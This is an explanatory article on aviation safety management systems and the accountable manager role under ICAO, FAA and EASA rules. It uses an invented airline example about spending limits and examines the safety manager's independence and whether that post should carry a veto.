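# Accountable managers and safety management systems in aviation, and whether AI developers should have an equivalent

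## What an accountable manager and a safety management system are

In civil aviation, an accountable manager is the one named person in an organisation who controls its money and staff and answers for its safety. Organisations that have one include airlines, repair stations, airports and aircraft manufacturers. The accountable manager works through a safety management system (SMS), an organisation-wide set of policies and processes for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking the controls and training staff.

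The people blamed for an accident often lacked the money or authority to prevent it. Suppose a mechanic misses an inspection and a part fails in flight. The mechanic is the obvious person to blame, but didn't decide how many people worked the night shift or choose the software that schedules inspections. If the company fires the mechanic, the next one works the same shift with the same software. The managers who made those choices may each have controlled only part of the problem. The head of maintenance points to the budget, and the finance director replies that nobody in finance can judge an inspection schedule. The role of accountable manager is an attempt to fix this by naming one person in advance who controls both the budget and the staff.

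The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, calls this person the "accountable executive", as does the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). "Accountable manager" is the European term, used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) defines the accountable executive as "a single, identifiable person having responsibility for the effective and efficient performance" of the SMS. This means that a committee cannot hold the post and that a regulator can name the person who does. Regulators also have tests for who may hold it, which mostly concern control of money and staff.

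### The four parts of an SMS

ICAO and the FAA divide an SMS into the same four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the rule that required US airlines to have an SMS, explains each component with airline examples.

**Safety policy** is a written commitment in which the organisation sets safety objectives, promises the resources to meet them, explains how staff report hazards and lists the behaviour it will not accept. Under ICAO's standards, the accountable manager signs it. An airline might promise not to discipline a pilot who reports an honest slip, but warn that it may discipline one who wilfully ignores a procedure. Aviation calls this balance a just culture. When the FAA consulted on its airline rule, Southwest Airlines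 and unions for pilots and flight attendants worried that airlines would use reports against the employees who made them, and asked for a non-punitive system. The FAA made the reporting confidential but left airlines free to discipline employees who wilfully disregard procedures.

**Safety risk management** means analysing risks in advance. The FAA requires it when an airline plans a new system, changes an existing one, writes a new operating procedure, or discovers a hazard or an ineffective control. The airline describes the operation and its surroundings, identifies the hazards, analyses the risk from each and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, the airline designs a control. ICAO defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident, and a safety risk as the predicted probability and severity of the hazard's consequences.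 When an airline opens a route to an airport in the mountains, for example, the high ground is the hazard, and the risk is how likely an aircraft is to hit it and how bad that would be. Controls could include extra crew training or a rule that crews land there only in daylight.

**Safety assurance** is the checking that comes afterwards, through audits, investigations, monitoring and confidential reports from employees. The FAA gives an example similar to the mechanic's case above. An airline's internal audits find that its maintenance tracking program has failed to identify required inspections, so staff have missed some and done others late. The airline may conclude that the program is defective and needs rebuilding, which goes back through risk management. Assurance and risk management therefore form a loop that can address faults in the software as well as mistakes by the person who used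 it.

**Safety promotion** covers training and communication. Suppose employees report that the procedure for loading data into the flight management computer is confusing (another of the FAA's cases), and the airline rewrites it. Safety promotion then means training pilots on the new version and telling them why it changed, both of which ICAO asks for.

How much of the business an SMS covers is less settled than the four headings suggest. The FAA confines it to what bears directly on air transport, which excludes activities such as advertising, building maintenance and payroll. EASA goes further in its published answers on the air operations rules, where it says an operator needs to assess any organisational change or decision for its effect on safety, even in finance or human resources. The two positions are closer than they look, since the FAA also wants airlines to consider how business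 needs constrain their operations. A hiring freeze among mechanics, for example, could well affect safety. That is part of the case for choosing an accountable manager who controls the budget.

Safety management systems also vary greatly in size. In January 2012 the FAA counted 90 airlines that its rule would cover, a third of them with ten or fewer aeroplanes. It did not expect a small carrier to build the system that a large one needs.

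### Accountability, responsibility, authority and liability

In aviation safety these words mean different things, though people use them more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. Arguments about the accountable manager tend to go wrong when people confuse them.

Annex 19 contains ICAO's standards on safety management. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) defines an **accountability** as an obligation that a person may not delegate, and **responsibilities** as functions and activities that a person may delegate. An accountable manager can therefore hand the entire daily running of the SMS to a safety manager, whom ICAO requires the organisation to appoint, but remains accountable for whether the system works.

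**Authority** is the power to decide. ICAO requires an organisation to define which levels of management may decide that a safety risk is tolerable. (In aviation, "the authority" also usually means the regulator.) A person can easily have responsibility without authority. For example, a safety manager may be responsible for tracking a fleet's defects but unable to order an aircraft out of service.

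**Legal liability** is exposure to a penalty or to a claim for damages. It depends on national law and does not follow automatically from any of the other three. Under Annex 19 the accountable manager is accountable "on behalf of the organization", a phrase that does not specify what, if anything, happens to that person after an accident.

In the missed inspections example, the head of maintenance was responsible for the tracking program. The accountable manager was accountable for an SMS that should have caught the program's failure. Whoever could approve the cost of a replacement had the authority to fix it. A court or regulator decides who is liable, which could be the company, one of these people, or nobody.

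The regulators do not use these terms consistently. ICAO's manual gives the accountable executive "responsibility" for the SMS, although Annex 19 reserves that word for things a person can delegate. The FAA describes the accountable executive as "ultimately responsible for the safety performance" of the airline's operations. Under that wording the executive answers for how safe the operation actually is, whereas ICAO's accountable executive answers for having an effective system. If an airline with a sound SMS still had a poor safety record one year, its executive could cite the SMS as a defence under ICAO's wording, which would be harder under the FAA's, at least on paper.

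### Whom the rules bind

Aviation safety rules come in three layers. ICAO's standards are at the top, and they bind states under the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944. A state that does not comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and the standard then does not bind it on that point. ICAO also issues recommended practices, which states undertake only to try to follow.

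Annex 19's requirements, such as "the service provider shall identify the accountable executive", apply to an airline only through its government. Each state must require an SMS from international airlines, the maintenance organisations that serve them, flight schools whose training exposes them to the risks of aircraft operations, air traffic services, certified aerodromes, and designers and manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers. The state must then satisfy itself that each system is acceptable.

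The middle layer consists of regulations that bind the organisations. In the European Union these include Regulation 965/2012 on air operations, and in the United States they are the federal aviation regulations, where part 5 contains the SMS requirements. An airline must meet these rules to obtain and keep its certificate, the authority's permission to operate.

Guidance sits below them. In Europe, EASA publishes "acceptable means of compliance", each of which describes one way to satisfy a binding rule. An operator can comply by following the description, or apply to use an alternative if the description does not suit its business. For example, EASA says the binding air operations rules do not mention a safety manager; the post appears only in the acceptable means of compliance, as one way of meeting the rule's objective. An airline can therefore normally replace its safety manager without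 the authority's prior approval, though the change does need approval if the accountable manager also fills that role. Annex 19, by contrast, makes the appointment of a safety manager a standard. The FAA's nearest equivalent to acceptable means of compliance is the advisory circular, and the FAA acknowledges that its circular on SMS is not binding.

In the European air operations rules, EASA writes "management system" where readers might expect "safety management system", because it wanted operators to build risk management into the systems they already had. Operators may call the result whatever they like, provided they can show it meets every requirement.

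### How the rules developed

Those older European systems were quality systems centred on internal audit, which operators ran under JAR-OPS and its successor, EU-OPS. JAR-OPS was the operations part of the Joint Aviation Requirements, a set of common codes that European regulators drew up before EASA existed. The European post of accountable manager probably comes from the same codes, though the year it first appeared is hard to establish. EASA kept the internal audit, renamed it compliance monitoring, and added risk management. The new requirements for airlines became fully applicable in October 2014.

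In March 2006, ICAO amended Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft, to require states to make each international air carrier establish an SMS. The annexes on licensing, airworthiness, air traffic services and aerodromes also came to include similar provisions, and ICAO gathered them into a single Annex 19. Its governing Council adopted the new annex in February 2013, and it applied from that November.

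The United States moved more slowly. In August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require an SMS of every airline and set a deadline of July 2012 for the final rule. The FAA published the rule in January 2015, nearly two and a half years late, and gave airlines until March 2018 to put a full system in place. The agency estimated that the rule's costs and its possible benefits would both be in the hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years. A separate rule for airports followed in 2023.

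The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) then extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours and much of aircraft manufacturing. On the manufacturing side, it covers companies that produce an aircraft, engine or propeller whose approved design they own or license, and companies that license their own designs to other producers. Congress had again pushed the FAA to act, with a law of December 2020, and the FAA also drew on an international review of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control system. The rule as published gave existing charter and air tour operators 36 months from 28 May 2024 to comply, until late May 2027. The FAA had first proposed 24 months.

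### Amendment 2 to Annex 19

ICAO's Council adopted the latest revision of Annex 19 on 23 June 2025. The revision was to become effective on 4 November 2025, unless a majority of states objected, and to apply from 26 November 2026.

For organisations that already have an SMS, the changes mostly concern the system's interfaces. The organisation has to describe its system and identify its interfaces with other organisations, and it must now look for hazards at both internal and external interfaces. An airline that contracts out its refuelling, for example, would have to look for hazards in the handover as well as on its own ramp. ICAO also restated the purposes of performance monitoring, which are to measure safety performance, measure progress towards the organisation's own safety objectives, and check that risk controls work. The requirement that an SMS be commensurate with the organisation's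 size and complexity appears to have moved from the standard to an explanatory note. ICAO expects these revisions to cost existing organisations little, but allows two to five years for the changes to performance monitoring.

The larger change is that Amendment 2 extends the SMS requirement to certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally, the maintenance organisations that serve them, and certified heliports. It also recommends that states consider from time to time whether other sectors should have an SMS, and ICAO mentions ground handling companies as a candidate.

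ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 1 to Annex 19* (2016), which applied from November 2019, made the last change to the accountable executive's duty. Before then, the accountable executive had "ultimate responsibility and accountability" for the SMS, and the safety manager was responsible for "an effective SMS". ICAO shortened the first phrase to "is accountable", in line with its rule that responsibilities are what a person can delegate. It also moved the word "effective" from the safety manager's duty to the accountable executive's. The safety manager is therefore responsible for running the system, and the accountable executive answers for whether it works.

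ICAO has not yet updated its guidance for Amendment 2. It planned a fifth edition of the *Safety Management Manual* for the end of 2025, but its website on safety management implementation still lists the fourth, which dates from 2018 and reflects Amendment 1.

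## Choosing and appointing the accountable manager

The chief executive is usually the obvious choice for accountable manager, and in ICAO's manual the two are typically the same person. The choice is harder when the chief executive has to ask a parent company for money, or when one company holds several certificates. Regulators therefore check what the person can actually decide instead of relying on the job title.

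### The tests for the post

The most explicit tests are in section 5.25(a) of the US federal aviation regulations, where the FAA sets four that the accountable manager must pass, whatever other jobs that person holds. The EU equivalent, point ORO.GEN.210(a) of the air operations rules, is only two sentences long, and EASA publishes it with guidance on applying it. ICAO's fuller wording comes from its manual, which is also guidance.

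| Subject | FAA, section 5.25(a) | EU rules, ORO.GEN.210(a) | ICAO manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Final authority over operations under the certificate | Authority to ensure that all activities can be carried out to the applicable requirements | Ultimate authority over the safe operation of the organisation, including power to stop an activity |
| Money | Controls the financial resources those operations require | Authority to ensure that all activities can be financed | Controls financial resources |
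| Staff | Controls the human resources those operations require | No separate test | Controls human resources |
| Safety | Retains ultimate responsibility for the safety performance of the operations | Responsible for establishing and maintaining an effective management system | Responsible for action on safety issues and risks, and for the response to accidents and incidents |

The American and European tests differ most on money. The FAA requires the accountable manager to control it, while the EU rule requires that the manager can make sure it is available. Someone who doesn't sign every large payment could pass the European test if the funding is secure, but might still fail the American one. Part 5 does not define "controls", so the strictness of the American test depends on how an inspector reads that word. The FAA does limit the requirement to the resources that the certified operations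 need, so an airline's accountable manager doesn't have to control the budget of a hotel chain that the same company owns.

EASA's guidance also allows someone other than the chief executive to be the accountable manager. The accountable manager should have overall responsibility for running the organisation, but if someone else is chief executive, the authority should make sure that the accountable manager has direct access to the chief executive and "the necessary air operations funding allocation". Part 5 has no such provision. A deputy whom the chief executive can overrule on operations would struggle to show "final authority", so in practice the American tests point more firmly to the chief executive.

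ICAO also wants the post at the highest level of the organisation, but acknowledges that large groups with many certificates may find it hard to pick the right person. If one legal entity holds all the certificates under a single SMS, such as an airline that also runs a repair station and a flight school, ICAO advises having one accountable manager for all of them. Where a single appointment is impossible, each certificate gets its own accountable manager, and the organisation has to define the lines of accountability between them and how they coordinate.

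In the smallest charter businesses, one pilot does everything. The FAA excuses that pilot from designating safety managers and from communicating the safety policy through the organisation. The four tests still apply, and the pilot still signs the policy.

### What the accountable manager can delegate

Section 5.25(b) gives the accountable manager five duties:

- ensure that the SMS is properly implemented and performing across all relevant areas
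- develop and sign the safety policy
- communicate the policy throughout the organisation
- review the policy regularly
- review safety performance regularly and direct action where it is substandard

The accountable manager must also approve the emergency response plan, where the organisation needs one, and designate enough managers to do the work listed in section 5.25(c) on the accountable manager's behalf. These managers, one of whom may be a safety manager, coordinate the SMS across the organisation, facilitate hazard identification and risk analysis, monitor whether risk controls work, ensure safety promotion, and report regularly to the accountable manager.

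If mechanics keep missing inspections, for instance, the safety manager can report the trend and recommend more staff, but the accountable manager is responsible for telling the airline to fix the problem.

ICAO's manual is more explicit about what nobody else may take on. It gives three examples of accountabilities that the accountable manager cannot delegate:

- ensuring that safety policies are appropriate and that staff know about them
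- ensuring that the organisation allocates the necessary money, people, training and equipment
- setting the limits of acceptable safety risk and resourcing the controls

The manual is less clear on decisions about individual risks. ICAO rules out delegating "decisions regarding safety risks", but later allows a lower-level manager to decide whether a risk is tolerable, up to a certain level, and to escalate anything above it. These passages conflict if taken literally, but the sensible reading is that the accountable manager sets the limits and other managers decide within them. A head of flight operations could then accept a minor risk without asking the accountable manager, but couldn't redefine what counts as minor. Part 5 fits this reading, because the FAA, like ICAO, has each organisation identify which levels of management may accept risk.

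### The dispute over a single person

Some commenters objected to putting one person in this position when the FAA consulted on its airline rule in 2010 and 2011. Bombardier, the Canadian aircraft manufacturer, said the proposal didn't let organisations delegate tasks to more than one executive where their size and complexity called for it. The Air Transport Association, as the main US airline trade body was then called, wanted the FAA to stop making the accountable manager responsible for implementing the SMS. Together with associations for regional airlines and other air carriers, it argued that this job suited the safety management representative better.

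The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, supported a single accountable manager. Cessna and the consultancy Futron wanted the FAA either to define the authority over operations and resources more clearly or to remove it from the paragraph. Futron added that the accountable manager should be in the operational chain rather than the normal safety chain.

The FAA kept the requirement that the accountable manager be "a single, identifiable person" with final authority and responsibility for safety performance. It replied that this ensures executive management is closely involved in overseeing safety. It also clarified that the accountable manager needs to be able to organise, direct and control the airline's activities, and to allocate the resources that make safety controls effective.

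The FAA did give airlines more flexibility one level below the accountable manager. It had proposed a single management representative to run the SMS, but several commenters asked to choose their own structure, and the final rule requires "sufficient management personnel" instead. At a small airline, the accountable manager could do this work alongside other duties, while a large airline could use a team with a leader. Whoever does the work must have direct access to the accountable manager.

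This largely answers Bombardier's objection, since an airline can spread the tasks over as many executives as it likes. The trade associations' proposal was different because it would have brought back the problem that the post exists to solve. A safety representative probably understands an SMS better than a chief executive does, but usually can't move money between departments or hire mechanics. The FAA's reply relied on an argument about incentives and authority. That argument is sound but limited, and the reply cited no data showing that one accountable manager works better than two.

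### Airports and their public owners

The FAA faced the same arguments when it extended SMS to airports through its 2023 rule, *Airport Safety Management System*. The agency expected most airports to designate their manager or director as the accountable executive. One commenter had read the proposal as allowing an accountable "organization structure" instead of one executive, and suggested that many airports might need one or more "responsible executives" to oversee the SMS. The FAA rejected that reading and declined to change or eliminate the post, which it called key to a successful SMS and consistent with international standards.

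Other commenters accepted the post but wanted to delegate it to a lower-level or operational manager who oversees the SMS directly. The FAA again refused, reasoning that the designation places responsibility for safety performance high up in the organisation. An airport may still appoint a "responsible executive or manager" for daily oversight. At a small airport, the accountable manager may do much of the SMS work personally.

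Publicly owned airports raise a harder problem. The certificate holder may be a city or a public airport authority, where an elected council or a board approves the money that the airport director spends. The FAA's definition still gives the accountable manager "control of the certificate holder's human and financial resources" for operations under the certificate. The agency added that it did not expect this to usurp the oversight role of the legislative body or authority that holds the certificate.

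So the director can have the control required of an accountable manager even if a council sets the annual budget and questions the director about it. The airport definition also omits one of the four tests in part 5, final authority over operations, which makes it easier to reconcile with a council. The FAA did not explain what should happen if the council refuses money for something the director considers necessary for safety. In that case, the FAA can at least hold the council responsible, because the certificate holder must still comply with the rules.

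### How the authority learns of the appointee and accepts them

In Europe, *Organisation Requirements for Air Operations*, the annex to Regulation 965/2012 that contains ORO.GEN.210, requires an applicant for an air operator certificate to give the authority the accountable manager's name. For the nominated persons, the managers responsible for functions such as flight operations and crew training, the applicant must supply qualifications and experience as well as names.

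Under EASA's acceptable means of compliance, the applicant tells the authority the accountable manager's position in the organisation, relevant qualifications and work experience, and the means of ensuring that all activities can be financed and carried out. The last item is probably the most useful, because it requires the applicant to explain where the money comes from. The accountable manager also signs a statement that the operator will continuously follow the applicable requirements and its own documentation.

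None of these provisions requires an exam, a minimum number of years in aviation or an interview. "Relevant" qualifications could mean a career in airline finance as easily as one in flying. National authorities can still ask to meet the candidate. An inspector could use the meeting to check whether the candidate understands the post, for example by asking what they can spend without permission or who could reverse a decision to ground the fleet.

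A separate provision in the 2012 text of *Organisation Requirements for Air Operations* covers changes. The operator must apply for and receive formal approval before making any change that affects its lines of responsibility and accountability, which include the accountable manager's direct accountability for safety. The provision does not specifically mention replacing the accountable manager, but it is hard to see how a replacement would leave those lines unaffected. EASA also insists on approval when the accountable manager doubles as safety manager, which supports this reading.

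When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the EU regulation as domestic law, so British airlines started from the same provisions, with the UK Civil Aviation Authority as the approving body. The UK and the EU can now amend their texts separately. The 2012 text they share does not cover interviewing or assessing candidates, so any difference in how the British authority does either would be a matter of its own practice.

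The FAA's approach is lighter, at least in part 5. An airline must identify its accountable manager, define that person's accountability in its safety policy, and have that person sign the policy. It must also show the FAA on request that its SMS meets the requirements. Part 5 does not require an interview or approval of the individual, and it does not specifically require the airline to notify the FAA of a replacement. When it wrote the airline rule, the FAA chose to accept each SMS rather than approve it, so that airlines could change their systems as their operations changed. It approved only the plan for introducing the system.

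The FAA requires an airport's safety policy to identify the accountable manager. An airport that keeps its SMS in a separate manual must send the FAA copies of any changes once a year, or sooner if asked. If the FAA relied on that requirement alone, it might learn of a new accountable manager months after the appointment.

The American rules address the accountable manager's knowledge mainly after the appointment. Part 5 requires the organisation to train the accountable manager, along with other managers and employees, in the competencies they need for their SMS duties, and to keep each person's training records for as long as they work there. The European application covers the candidate's qualifications and experience before the appointment, so a European authority can more easily stop a weak one, whereas the FAA would more likely discover it through inspection. Neither approach does much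 to ensure that the person has power inside the company, which a curriculum vitae doesn't show.

ICAO also advises reviewing the safety policy and objectives when a new accountable manager takes over, which gives the new manager a reason to read the policy before signing it.

### An invented example: the €250,000 limit

Suppose an airline called Tarn Air has 25 regional aircraft and belongs to a travel group. The airline's chief executive, who is also its accountable manager, may commit up to €250,000 on any one item. Anything above that needs the consent of the parent company's finance committee, which meets once a month, even if the annual budget already includes the spending.

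The head of maintenance reports that the night shift is too small and that mechanics are starting to miss inspections. Four more mechanics would cost €300,000 a year, or €75,000 each. The chief executive agrees that the airline needs them, but has to ask the parent company.

The chief executive passes the FAA's first test, final authority over operations, provided that nobody at the parent can overrule a decision to cancel flights or ground aircraft. The spending limit doesn't prevent the chief executive from doing either. The chief executive seems to fail the second test, control of financial resources, because an engine overhaul could cost far more than €250,000, and an airline cannot operate for long without paying for such things. The same problem arises with the third test, control of human resources, because the chief executive can choose whom to hire but cannot approve hiring a group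 of four. The chief executive meets the fourth test, ultimate responsibility for safety performance, on paper, and would retain that responsibility even after the parent had refused to approve the mechanics.

Tarn Air's arrangement is only partly comparable to that of publicly owned airports, which it might cite as evidence that the FAA lets a body above the accountable manager control the budget. A city that holds an airport certificate must itself comply with the FAA's rules, whereas Tarn Air's parent holds no certificate. It can therefore refuse the money while another company answers to the authority for the result. The parent's spending limit also differs from an annual budget vote because it lets the parent veto individual purchases after approving the budget.

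The EU test is whether the chief executive has the authority to ensure that all activities can be financed and carried out to the rules. Tarn Air could pass if its parent had committed to funding them. If it has only a monthly committee that has usually approved its requests, it probably shouldn't pass. EASA's guidance on direct access and a funding allocation concerns accountable managers who are not chief executives, so it doesn't strictly apply, but its reasoning is still relevant because Tarn Air's chief executive depends on someone else for money in much the same way. The airline would in any case have to explain how it is financed when it applied for its certificate, and that explanation should include the limit.

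Tarn Air's chief executive only partly fits ICAO's wording. The chief executive sits at the highest level of the company and can make many decisions on its behalf, but lacks full control of its resources. ICAO also lists resource allocation among the accountabilities that the accountable manager cannot delegate. Here the parent company has taken over the decision, which has the same effect as delegating it to a subordinate, because the person accountable for the allocation doesn't make it.

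Tarn Air has three plausible remedies.

The airline could name a parent company executive as accountable manager, perhaps the group's finance director. This would give the accountable manager control over funding, but the executive may spend most of the week on hotels and package holidays and learn about night-shift operations only from quarterly reports. The finance director would need final authority over flying as well as spending, since EASA expects the accountable manager to have overall responsibility for running the organisation. The change would also need the authority's prior approval under the European rules. This remedy works only if the parent executive really runs the airline. Otherwise, the accountable manager would have the money but little knowledge of the operation.

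Raising the limit is simpler. With a €1 million limit, the chief executive could hire the mechanics immediately. But any figure is somewhat arbitrary, and an engine overhaul or a new simulator might still exceed it. The parent company could also lower the limit in a bad year, when pressure on safety spending is likely to be greatest. Tarn Air would do better to base the figure on its largest safety and maintenance costs of the past several years.

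The third remedy is a guaranteed safety budget that the chief executive can spend without the parent company's consent. This comes closest to the funding allocation in EASA's guidance, and the person who runs the airline remains the accountable manager. But safety spending is hard to separate from other spending. Four mechanics make the airline safer and also help its flights leave on time, so the parent could argue that their wages belong in the ordinary budget. A fixed budget can also run out before the end of the year.

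The third remedy is the best if the parent guarantees the chief executive the power to spend as well as a sum of money. A board resolution could let the chief executive spend whatever the airline needs to comply with the rules or to bring a risk within its accepted limits, and tell the finance committee afterwards. The parent would keep its veto over new routes, marketing and aircraft orders. A higher general spending limit would still help with routine purchases and reduce arguments over what counts as safety spending.

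Even with a resolution in place, the group may not have the money to pay for the mechanics. In that case, the chief executive still has the authority to cut the schedule until the existing night shift can complete its inspections. The resolution should therefore also bar the parent from reversing that cut.

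## Setting up the safety manager and the safety review board

An accountable manager who controls the money also needs to know about safety problems, such as a night shift missing inspections. Chief executives spend little time in the hangar, so they depend on a safety manager to collect this information. In Europe, the accountable manager usually also chairs the safety review board, a committee of senior managers that acts on the information.

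### The European structure

The fullest description of the structure is in AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1), one of EASA's acceptable means of compliance. It covers what EASA calls complex operators, which mostly means those with more than 20 staff. The text in EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2019) gives the safety manager seven functions:

- facilitate hazard identification, risk analysis and risk management
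- monitor whether managers carry out the measures in the safety action plan
- report periodically on safety performance
- maintain the safety management documents
- ensure that safety management training is available and good enough
- advise on safety matters
- ensure that the operator starts and follows up internal investigations of occurrences and accidents

A large airline may divide this work among several people, but the accountable manager should then name one of them as the safety manager, who acts as the "unique focal point".

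None of the seven functions involves running flights or spending money on other departments. If mechanics miss inspections, the safety manager can have the cause investigated and check whether the replacement software has arrived, but someone else has to buy it. The job therefore depends heavily on persuasion. EASA lists "influencing and leadership skills" among the competencies it expects, along with knowledge of human factors and investigation techniques and experience of the organisation's operations.

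The accountable manager chairs the safety review board, whose members are the heads of functional areas, such as flight operations and maintenance. The board monitors safety performance against the operator's policy and objectives, whether safety actions happen on time, and whether the safety management processes work. It should also ensure that the operator allocates enough resources to achieve the safety performance it has set itself. A request for more mechanics therefore goes to the person who can approve it, in front of the colleagues whose budgets may be cut to pay for it. Because the board has a duty over resources, it would be wise to include the finance director, though EASA's text doesn't mention one.

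The safety manager is not a listed member of the board but, under the same text, "may attend, as appropriate", and may give the accountable manager any information needed for a decision. Read literally, this would let a board review safety performance without the person who measures it. An operator should have the safety manager attend routinely. It should also decide how often the board meets, because EASA doesn't set an interval.

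Below the board there may be a safety action group of managers, supervisors and staff from operational areas. It can be permanent or temporary, and a large operator may have several. In the British version of the guidance, the CAA's *GM2 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, the group takes strategic direction from the board, monitors operational safety, defines actions to mitigate risks and assesses the effect of operational changes. EASA's text for flight schools is almost the same, except that the group should "resolve identified risks" rather than define actions to mitigate them. The British wording is more realistic, since supervisors can work out that the night shift needs four more mechanics but usually can't hire them.

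### What is binding in Europe

The binding rule, ORO.GEN.200, mentions neither the safety manager nor the safety review board. As it stands in British law (the CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*), it does require a function that monitors compliance and reports its findings to the accountable manager.

The safety manager and the safety review board are set out in EASA's acceptable means of compliance, and EASA presumes that an operator which follows these meets the rule. An operator without a board would have to show that its alternative works, which is a good reason for most operators to have a board. The safety action group appears only in guidance material, which explains the rules, so an operator can leave it out.

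### The looser American requirement

Part 5 requires only "sufficient management personnel" to run the SMS, and mentions no review board or action group.

The FAA had first proposed requiring a single management representative so that the whole airline would introduce the SMS consistently. Delta argued that one of the managers the FAA already required should be enough. The FAA said that one person reporting to the accountable manager was "conceptually the most direct means of establishing a point of responsibility". But it dropped the requirement because airlines differ so much that prescribing one method "may stifle innovation and creativity".

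EASA's compromise is better for a large airline. It also allows a team but requires a leader. The FAA mentions a team leader only as one possible arrangement, so an airline could divide the SMS among four managers, each assuming that another is following up the missed inspections. Naming a leader takes very little effort and leaves the airline free to organise the rest of the team as it likes.

An older rule requires airlines to have a full-time Director of Safety, as well as a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief inspector and a chief pilot for each category of aircraft. The rule, which dates from 1995, is section 119.65 of the US federal aviation regulations, *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*. The airline's manual must set out each post's duties and authority. But the section doesn't list what a Director of Safety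 does, and part 5 doesn't require the airline to put that person in charge of the SMS, although the FAA accepts that arrangement.

Many American airlines had set up safety committees before the rule existed. By January 2012, 72 of about 90 had joined the FAA's voluntary pilot project. The FAA found that at the larger ones, each division typically had a safety committee under its most senior manager, supported by a working group of specialists. Most also had a corporate committee that included the airline's top executives. This is close to the European structure, but the airlines chose it and could presumably abandon it.

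The Association of Flight Attendants complained that the FAA's proposal treated front-line employees as a source of reports and gave them no part in decisions. The FAA replied that some airlines do include them, and that employees who sit on safety boards must be trained for it, but it did not require airlines to give them seats. The European guidance does suggest including operational staff in the action group.

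| Part of the structure | EU air operations rules | US rules for airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Safety manager | Acceptable means of compliance | Binding: sufficient management personnel, and a full-time Director of Safety |
| Safety review board | Acceptable means of compliance | Not required by part 5 |
| Safety action group | Guidance | Not required by part 5 |
| Compliance monitoring | Binding, with findings reported to the accountable manager | Binding duty to audit, but no separate manager required by part 5 |

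### How the rules protect independence

A safety manager who reports to the head of maintenance will find it hard to tell the chief executive that maintenance is failing. Direct access to the accountable manager avoids this problem. The FAA calls for direct access only in its explanation of the 2015 rule, while the regulation requires only regular reports. EASA's text lets the safety manager communicate with the accountable manager, which is close to direct access.

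EASA has confirmed that no guidance prevents the safety manager of a complex operator from also holding a line management post as a nominated person, such as head of flight operations. The operator has to judge whether one person can do both jobs, and the authority then assesses the arrangement against the operator's size and risks. Even if one person has time for both, the combination is a poor one at an airline of any size, because a head of flight operations who is also safety manager has to advise the accountable manager on whether their own operations are safe.

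Compliance monitoring has stronger protection. The compliance monitoring manager checks whether people follow the rules and the operator's own procedures, while the safety manager also considers whether those procedures control the risk. If mechanics complete every inspection on the schedule but the schedule omits a part that cracks, a compliance audit could find nothing wrong. The two functions still depend on each other. *GM1 CAMO.A.200 Management system*, the CAA's guidance for organisations that manage aircraft maintenance, explains that most aviation safety regulations are themselves general-purpose risk controls, so someone independent has to check that people comply with them.

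Under EASA's acceptable means of compliance, the compliance monitoring manager should have direct access to the accountable manager and to every part of the operator. This person should not hold any of the other nominated posts, and no auditor should audit work they are responsible for. One person may be both safety manager and compliance monitoring manager, provided the accountable manager gives both functions enough resources. Someone else then needs to audit the SMS procedures.

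The binding European rule also requires the operator to report compliance findings to the accountable manager. The safety manager's warnings to the same person are covered only by an acceptable means of compliance, which is not binding. A warning that a lawful procedure is dangerous therefore has less legal support than a finding that a logbook is incomplete, although the warning may matter far more.

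### Whether the safety manager should have a veto

Neither EASA nor the FAA gives the safety manager power to ground an aircraft or block another manager's decision. The safety manager advises, while the managers who run flying and maintenance make the decisions under the accountable manager. Neither regulator's text explains why, but the rest of the structure suggests several reasons.

One reason not to give the safety manager a veto is that it would blur responsibility. The FAA requires each organisation to make all its managers accountable for assessing hazards and keeping risk controls effective in their own areas. Suppose the head of maintenance needed the safety manager's approval to postpone a repair. The head of maintenance could then treat the approval as proof that the delay was safe, and after an accident each could blame the other, which the accountable manager's post exists to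 prevent.

A veto would also compromise the safety manager's reporting, because a safety manager who had approved the delay would later have to tell the accountable manager whether it had been a mistake. The safety manager may know less about engines than the head of maintenance. And an absolute veto would conflict with the FAA's requirement that the accountable manager have final authority over operations.

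One argument for giving the safety manager a veto is that advice is easy to ignore. The managers who receive it also answer for delays and budgets, and the safety manager's own career may depend on the accountable manager. There is also a reason to require two people to agree before a flight leaves: wrongly cancelling it loses the airline some revenue and annoys passengers, while wrongly operating it could destroy the aircraft and kill everyone on board.

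How much the lack of a veto matters depends on what a safety manager can do when overruled. Suppose the safety manager at Tarn Air wants to cancel some early departures until the night shift has more mechanics, and the head of flight operations refuses. The safety manager can go straight to the chief executive, who is the accountable manager. The disagreement can also go into the risk register, which is a table of hazards. EASA's *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system* provides an optional template for the register, with columns for existing controls, severity, likelihood and the owner of each action. If the early departures lead mechanics to skip required inspections, the compliance monitoring manager can raise a finding too. In this case, the lack of a veto does little harm as long as the chief executive is available and willing to listen.

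If the chief executive also refuses, the safety manager has fewer options:

- The next periodic report can repeat the warning, which makes it harder for the chief executive to claim ignorance later. Under the FAA's rules the accountable manager must direct action on substandard safety performance, so a documented trend carries more weight than a single objection.
- Under the same rules, employees can use a confidential reporting system without fear of reprisal. But the reports stay inside an airline unless the FAA asks for them. Only manufacturers that hold both the design and production certificates for a product must send the FAA a summary, every six months.
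- The safety manager can resign. EASA expects an operator to tell the authority at least 20 days before a planned change of safety manager, and section 119.65 gives an American airline 10 days to report a change or vacancy in the Director of Safety's post. Neither provision requires the company to say why the person left, though an inspector could ask.

Neither ORO.GEN.200 nor part 5 gives the safety manager a right of appeal to the company's directors or to the authority. Other laws, such as whistleblowing laws, may protect a safety manager who goes to the authority anyway, but doing so is a much bigger step than an appeal.

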